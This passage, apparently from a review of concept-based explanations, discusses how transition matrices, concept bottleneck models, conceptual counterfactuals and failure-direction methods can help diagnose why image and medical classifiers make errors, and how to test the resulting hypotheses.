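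The paper's introduction sets a higher standard, which is that explanations should correct misconceptions and improve users' performance. Researchers can measure both. Ming and colleagues also want experts to trust a model before adopting it, but one of the four questions their tool should help answer is when and where the model is likely to fail, and a user who knows that also knows when not to trust it.

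The experiment by Shen and colleagues is another reason not to rely on what users report. People with the flow chart gave the most correct answers but didn't rate their display as the easiest, so a researcher who had collected only the ratings would have seen no benefit. Reported trust could mislead in the opposite direction, for example if a list of familiar medical terms reassures a doctor even when the values are wrong.

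A controlled study could test for this. Researchers would show doctors a set of cases that includes enough of the network's errors, and randomly assign each doctor to one of four displays: the prediction alone, the prediction with T's estimates, the prediction with the measured values, or the prediction with estimates from a matrix fitted to shuffled patients. The shuffled matrix is a placebo, and if it raised trust as much as the real one, trust would be a poor measure of the explanation's quality. The display with measured values is needed because doctors might do just as well with ordinary measurements that don't come from the network. The main outcome would be how often doctors accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones.

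## Can a mapping to concepts explain why a model made an error?

A transition matrix can't explain an error by itself, because it leaves out the step from hidden features to class scores. It can show which concepts could be read from the hidden features when the network made the error, which can suggest causes to test. Other concept-based methods deal with errors directly. The best evidence for them comes from experiments in which researchers changed the image, the hidden features or the training data, then checked whether the errors went away.

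### A change that corrects the prediction

An explanation of an error has to name a feature whose change would have corrected the prediction. Suppose the ECG network misses a PVC whose QRS complex lasts 125 milliseconds, just above the 120 in the guidelines. If the network recognises the beat after the complex is stretched to 140 milliseconds, with the rest of the recording unchanged, the short duration is a good explanation. If the network still misses the beat, the duration isn't enough to explain the error, even if it is unusual for a PVC.

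But some changes correct a prediction without explaining much. Stretching the complex to 300 milliseconds might also correct it, although hardly any real beat has a complex that wide. And if the complex already lasted 180 milliseconds, widening it further might correct the prediction even though its width wasn't the problem. A useful change therefore stays within the range of real cases and replaces an unusual value with a typical one. Several changes may qualify, so one error can have more than one correct explanation. The label also has to be right, or there may be no error to explain.

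### Right or wrong concepts, right or wrong predictions

To examine an error with T, an analyst needs the measured concepts of that case as well as the estimated ones. Four combinations are possible:

| Estimated concepts | Prediction | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The hidden features contain the concepts | Whether the prediction depends on them |
| Right | Wrong | The last layer had this information available | Whether it weighted the concepts badly or something else outweighed them |
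| Wrong | Wrong | The estimate and the prediction failed on the same case | Whether the network lost the concept or T misread it, and whether a correct value would have helped |
| Wrong | Right | The network found the right class although T couldn't read the concept | Whether the network ignores the concept or stores it in a nonlinear form |

When a concept estimate and the network's prediction are both wrong, the wrong estimate can't have caused the wrong prediction. Suppose T estimates no slant for a strongly slanted four, and the network classifies it as a nine. The network would have made the same prediction if nobody had computed T. At most, both are wrong because the hidden features misrepresent the slant.

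In a concept bottleneck model, a wrongly predicted concept can cause the error. Such a network first predicts a list of concepts and then computes the class from those predictions alone. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to sort errors into slices, groups of cases that fail in a similar way. In one test, a network had to add two handwritten digits between 0 and 3, and the concepts were the digits themselves. One slice contained pairs of threes in which the network misread the right-hand 3 as a 2 and so answered 5 instead of 6.

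In another slice, the network read both digits as ones but still gave the wrong sum. The researchers had planted this fault by colouring 90% of the pairs of ones red, so the network had rarely seen such a pair in any other colour. The slice is a counterexample to Konforti and colleagues' argument that systematic errors in these models must originate in the concept predictions. Fixing this fault would take more pairs of ones in other colours, whereas the misread threes would need more varied images of threes.

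Correct predictions can likewise depend on wrong concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the value of every concept that the labels marked as present in photographs of birds. Across about 5,800 test images, this corrected 60.67% of the errors (roughly 830) but made 9.92% of the correct predictions wrong (roughly 440). Some of those 440 may have been correct only because two mistakes cancelled out. Others may have changed only because the edit was too large, since it added a fixed amount instead of setting each concept to its true value.

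For ordinary networks, T is most informative when the concepts are right but the prediction is wrong, because this combination rules out one cause of the error. Barmak and colleagues don't compare estimated and measured concepts for individual test cases, so readers can't tell which combination their networks' errors belong to.

### Agreement on the errors alone

An accurate network makes few errors, so overall agreement says little about them. Let e be the network's error rate, and let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of its correct and its wrong predictions that a copy based on the mapped features reproduces. Then

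overall agreement = (1 − e) × f₁ + e × f₂

The ECG network has a test accuracy of 99.13%, so its error rate e is 0.87%. A copy that matched the network on every case it classified correctly but reproduced none of its errors would agree with it 99.13% of the time. Reproducing all the errors would raise agreement by only 0.87 percentage points.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't solve this problem. The database annotations contain none of the network's errors, yet in both medical experiments they have a higher kappa with the network's predictions than the labels from the mapped features do. The results are therefore compatible with mapped features that reproduce none of the errors.

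T is also fitted on few examples of errors. Barmak and colleagues report that the ECG network was 99.95% accurate on its training data, which leaves about 26 errors among the 52,180 beats used to fit T. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) gives a similar reason to look for groups of errors in separate validation data: networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so their few mistakes there reveal little about mistakes on new data.

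No published transition-matrix experiment appears to report agreement between the mapped features and the network on only the cases the network gets wrong. Barmak and colleagues report kappa over all test cases. *Explainable Deep Learning* uses image similarity and F1 scores against the true stances, and neither measure compares the mapped features with the network's own predictions.

For the ECG data, a test set of about 13,000 beats would contain about 113 errors. If the copy reproduced half of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 59%, which is wide but informative. An error should count as reproduced only if the copy gives the same wrong class as the network, because a copy that is merely inaccurate will also fail on some of these beats. The heart scans can't support such an estimate, because an accuracy above 96.5% on 50 patients leaves at most one error, if each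 patient counts once.

### Splitting the margin

Even a copy that reproduced every error wouldn't identify their causes, since it could rely on information the network doesn't use. Finding the causes requires returning to the class scores. The margin is the correct class's score minus the predicted class's score, so it is negative for every error. In the last layer, the margin is a weighted sum of the hidden features plus a constant, where each feature's weight is its weight for the correct class minus its weight for the predicted class.

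Take an image with hidden features (2, −1, 3) and margin weights (1, 1, −1). The margin is

2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2

and the network chooses the wrong class. Now suppose that there are two concepts, equal to the first two hidden features. T estimates them perfectly, as 2 and −1, and together they contribute +1 to the margin, which favours the correct class. The residual is −3 and comes entirely from the third feature, which has no concept. A user who saw only T's output would find two accurate values that support the correct class and no sign of a problem.

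Raising the first concept from 2 to 5 would also correct the prediction. But if correctly classified images of this class typically have a value of 2 for the first concept and 0 for the third, the third concept is the better explanation. Setting it to 0 changes the margin from −2 to +1.

For any T, let h be the row of hidden features and v the column of margin weights. We can write v = Tc + r, where c contains one weight per concept, and r is whatever remains. The margin is then

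hv = (hT)c + hr

The first term is the concept part, because hT contains the estimated concepts, and the second is the residual. A common choice of c makes Tc as close to v as possible, which makes r perpendicular to every column of T. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) similarly splits the hidden features into concept parts and a perpendicular remainder, and divides each class score accordingly.

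The result depends heavily on the choices behind it. The table splits the same error in four ways:

| Concepts and method | Concept part | Residual | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2, perpendicular remainder | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Feature 1, and the sum of features 2 and 3, perpendicular remainder | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| Features 1, 2 and 3 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Features 1 and 2, regression over many images | −1 | −1 | −2 |

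The residual disappears with three concepts, but any three concepts whose columns in T are independent would remove it, even if the concepts were meaningless. The last row assumes that feature 3 tends to equal feature 1. Their contributions to the margin then cancel on average, so a regression of the margin on the two concepts gives the first a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1. The concepts now appear to favour the wrong class, although neither the image nor the network has changed.

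Neither method is correct in every situation. The perpendicular split follows the network's weights, but it changes if someone rewrites the hidden features along other axes or in other units. The regression isn't affected by this, but it depends on the sample, and its concept part includes the effects of anything that accompanies the concepts. An analyst should therefore say which split was used and check whether the concept part keeps its sign under the other.

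The residual can be large. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) tested PCBM-h, an existing method that adds an unexplained component to a concept-based classifier. On chest X-rays, that component accounted for 35% to 79% of the margin. Their own classifier has no residual, because it learns its concepts during training and adds up their contributions to get the class scores. It then groups 144 concepts into four to six axes, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. The contributions of the axes, plus a constant for each class, add up exactly to the margin.

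Across 96 misclassified blood cells, an axis that tracks cell maturity accounted for 58% of the margin on average. Most of these errors were between neighbouring stages of maturity, where specialists also disagree. The decomposition is exact, but the names of the axes are uncertain because they are assigned only after training, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an axis may not correspond to a single clinical variable.

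A concept can also matter to both classes but contribute little to the choice between them. If "hound-like" adds 5 to the score for a beagle and 4 to the score for an English foxhound, it contributes only 1 to the margin. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) separates these two effects for each concept and finds such shared evidence for this pair of breeds. *FaCT* (2025) describes a basketball photograph that a network classified as volleyball. One of the concepts involved was "jersey", and the images that activate it most include both sports. Knowing only that the network detected a jersey would therefore explain little about why it chose volleyball.

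### Conceptual counterfactuals

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) searched directly for changes that correct an error. They collected 170 concepts, such as stripes, snow and blur, usually with 100 images that show the concept and 100 that don't. For each concept, they computed a direction, or CAV, in the network's penultimate layer. They kept the 168 concepts whose underlying classifiers were at least 70% accurate on new images.

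For a misclassified image with hidden features h, the method looks for the weights w that minimise

L(y, h + wC) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

where C contains the concept directions, and L is small when the last layer gives the correct class y a high probability. The two penalties keep the weights small and push most of them towards zero, so that the explanation is short. There are also limits on each weight. The method can't add a concept that the image already shows, remove one that is absent, or add more of a concept than occurs in real images.

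These limits matter when a class has two shortcuts. The researchers trained a network on photos of dogs either with water or on a bed. For a misclassified image of a dog in water, a simpler version of the method suggested adding water, even though the image already contained it. The limits lowered the score for water.

To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal and planted a false clue in each. In one, every training image of a dog also contained snow. They then applied the method to misclassified images that lacked the clue. The clue was among the three highest-scoring concepts in 95% of cases, compared with 4% for a network trained without the clue and 2% for concepts chosen at random. An earlier method, CoCoX, reached 73%.

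The test shows convincingly that the method can detect what a network has learned to rely on. It is weaker evidence about the cause of each individual error. The network that had learned to associate dogs with snow was right about 76% of dogs with snow and 12% of dogs without it, so the lack of snow probably explains most of its errors. But another network was right about 82% of elephants with buildings and 72% of elephants without them. If the images were otherwise equally difficult, adding a building would on balance correct only about 10 of every 28 errors. Yet "building" was among the top three concepts for every error. (The accuracies come from 50 images of each kind, so the gap is uncertain.)

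The choice of layer probably contributes to this. As with TCAV, a concept direction in the penultimate layer has the same effect on every image, and only the limits and the competing classes differ between images. The explanations therefore depend more on the weights of the last layer than on the image.

The method also depends on having the right concepts. When the researchers removed the planted concept from the list, the top results were often still related to it. For dogs on beds, the top five included "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard". But for dogs in snow, they were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", and few people would guess snow from those.

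In a test on medical images, the method listed "dark skin" among the three main obstacles for 23 of 24 misclassified images of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin. This explanation is plausible because the training data contained only 24 examples of the condition on dark skin, compared with 259 on the lightest skin tones. A dermatologist also found the method's explanations plausible. But the network classified only 20% of all images correctly, so it might have misclassified many of the same cases on light skin. For a chest X-ray network trained only on frontal images, the method listed the side view as the main obstacle for all 150 misclassified side views. This explanation could be tested on patients who also have a frontal image, by checking whether the network classifies that image correctly.

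The paper contains one direct test of this kind. The researchers gradually removed the colour from photographs of green apples. As the network became less likely to recognise the apples, the score for "greenness" rose. The researchers knew the loss of colour was the cause because they had changed nothing else.

Later methods apply the same idea to concept bottleneck models. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) replaces wrong concept values with the true ones, starting with the most helpful correction, until the prediction changes. The paper calls the result the minimal set of changes. This is true for a linear classifier with two classes, where the effects of the corrections add up, but in other models the procedure may miss a smaller set. It also requires the true concept values. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) uses concepts to correct an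 ordinary network. In one example, the network misclassified an aircraft as a different model, and deleting a concept related to the landing gear corrected the error. Such examples show that an edit can work, but not how often it would make correct predictions wrong.

### Directions of failure

One can also look for what the errors have in common, rather than start from a list of concepts. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) trained a linear classifier for each class to separate the validation images a network got right from those it got wrong. The direction from right to wrong describes a pattern of failure. Because they worked in CLIP's space, they could look for the captions that best matched each direction.

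They tested this on a network trained mostly on old men and young women to tell old faces from young ones. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, with 20 broad categories, they removed most of the training images of one subcategory from each, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. The caption for the underrepresented subcategory ranked first for 80% of the categories and in the top two for 95%.

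The researchers also tried to repair the networks. For a network trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10, the caption "a photo of a white cat on the grass" described the difficult cats. They generated 100 images per class from such captions and retrained the last layer. This improved accuracy on similar real images more than adding generic images did. Targeted captions brought no comparable benefit for the easy images, such as cats indoors. The method had therefore found a real gap in what the network had learned, but the repair doesn't show whether the cat's colour, the grass or their combination caused the errors.

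The chest X-ray result is harder to interpret. Among patients without fluid around the lungs, the percentages in the paper imply that the network misclassified about 18% of front-to-back images and 9% of back-to-front images. The method flagged many of the front-to-back ones. But back-to-front images require a patient who can stand, so the two groups also differ in how ill the patients are. The position of the X-ray machine might cause the extra errors or only be correlated with their cause.

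This approach worked less well in the network's own hidden features, where T operates, because a network can memorise unusual training images and represent them differently from similar new ones. It finds only the most prominent pattern for each class. It also needs enough errors, so the researchers chose a weaker network for CIFAR-10.

Looking at the least confident predictions is simpler, but it was less reliable at finding the difficult groups. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) gives one reason. A network's confidence, taken as the highest class probability, is a single number. In a network with 768 hidden features, small changes in 767 perpendicular directions barely affect that number, yet those directions may contain signs that an image is unusual. But a feature that helps to detect an error did not necessarily cause it.

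More recent work uses named attributes to find slices. Konforti and colleagues tested one such method, CB-SLICE, on networks when they already knew which groups the networks would fail on. For each group, they took the ten most typical members of the best-matching slice and counted how many belonged to the group. On average, 78% to 100% did for CB-SLICE, depending on the dataset and training method, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino, an earlier method. On one dataset, another earlier method did slightly better than CB-SLICE.

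The comparison favours CB-SLICE because it searches only among errors and because the concept list already included attributes that defined the difficult groups, such as the background or the colour red. With a less complete list, the method could miss the cause, as in the missing-snow example. Konforti and colleagues leave repairing the model to future work, while *HiBug2* (2025) combines the search for slices with repair and is also meant to predict errors that don't occur in the validation data.

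Networks that distinguish landbirds from waterbirds often rely on the background, but this can be an incomplete explanation of their errors. The network studied by Konforti and colleagues was right about roughly 80% of landbirds photographed on water. In one slice of misclassified landbirds, it had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The errors seem to come from the combination of the background and the wrong size prediction.

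### From a hypothesis to a test

A concept mapping can be useful for investigating errors even if it isn't faithful, as long as it suggests causes that people can test, because a test can reject a wrong suggestion. Almost anyone can understand straightening a misclassified digit, and a program can do it, whereas nobody can work out from the image how to change hidden feature 212. A short list of concepts also gives people a manageable number of experiments to run instead of an open-ended search.

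In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, a mapping to concepts helped explain a model's errors. They drew a green dot on 90% of the training images of melanoma, a skin cancer, and on 5% of the other images. When they moved the dot to other classes in the test images, accuracy was 58.1%. Most of the dot's influence was on one axis, and a separate model that matches images with text labelled the end of that axis "a green dot". Removing the axis raised accuracy to 78.0%, while removing the best alternative lowered it slightly. A network trained without the dots reached about 85%, so the repair was substantial but incomplete.

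They also looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. They suspected five axes because these were most strongly related to how or in what setting the image was taken. Further tests supported the suspicion for the position of the chest X-ray but ruled out film rotation, crowding in images of bone marrow, and an axis related to how skin images were taken. Without these tests, a reader would have had the same reason to suspect all of them. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, similarly treat each suspected slice as a hypothesis and check it statistically when looking for errors in tasks such as object detection.

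An engineer using a transition matrix could proceed in the same way. Suppose a network has classified 60 strongly slanted fours as nines. The engineer straightens them and runs the network again. If this corrects 45 of the 60, while a control change that alters about as many pixels corrects only eight, the slant matters for most of these errors. Slanting upright fours that the network classifies correctly should then produce new errors, and neither result depends on the matrix being right.

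Measuring the slants directly would have suggested the same hypothesis without T, but T, like other probes, can help locate the fault. If it estimates the slant as accurately for the misclassified fours as for the others, retraining the last layer may be enough. If its estimates are much worse for the misclassified fours, the earlier layers may need retraining too. T can also estimate concepts for images that nobody has measured, as long as they resemble the images used to fit it.

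Testing many concepts can also produce false positives. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 irrelevant heart measurements would appear related to the errors by chance, as would about 51 of 1,024 irrelevant word scores. The engineer should therefore use one set of errors to choose hypotheses and another to test them.

Some concepts are also difficult to change in isolation. Enlarging the left ventricle in a heart scan alters its wall and the surrounding tissue, and an edited image may contain artefacts that affect the network. Huang and colleagues generate such images and measure the edits' side effects. For blood cells, the edits moved the intended axis 4 to 14 times as much as the other axes. Where no convincing edit is possible, researchers can compare patients who differ in one measurement but are otherwise similar, though these patients may still differ in unmeasured ways.
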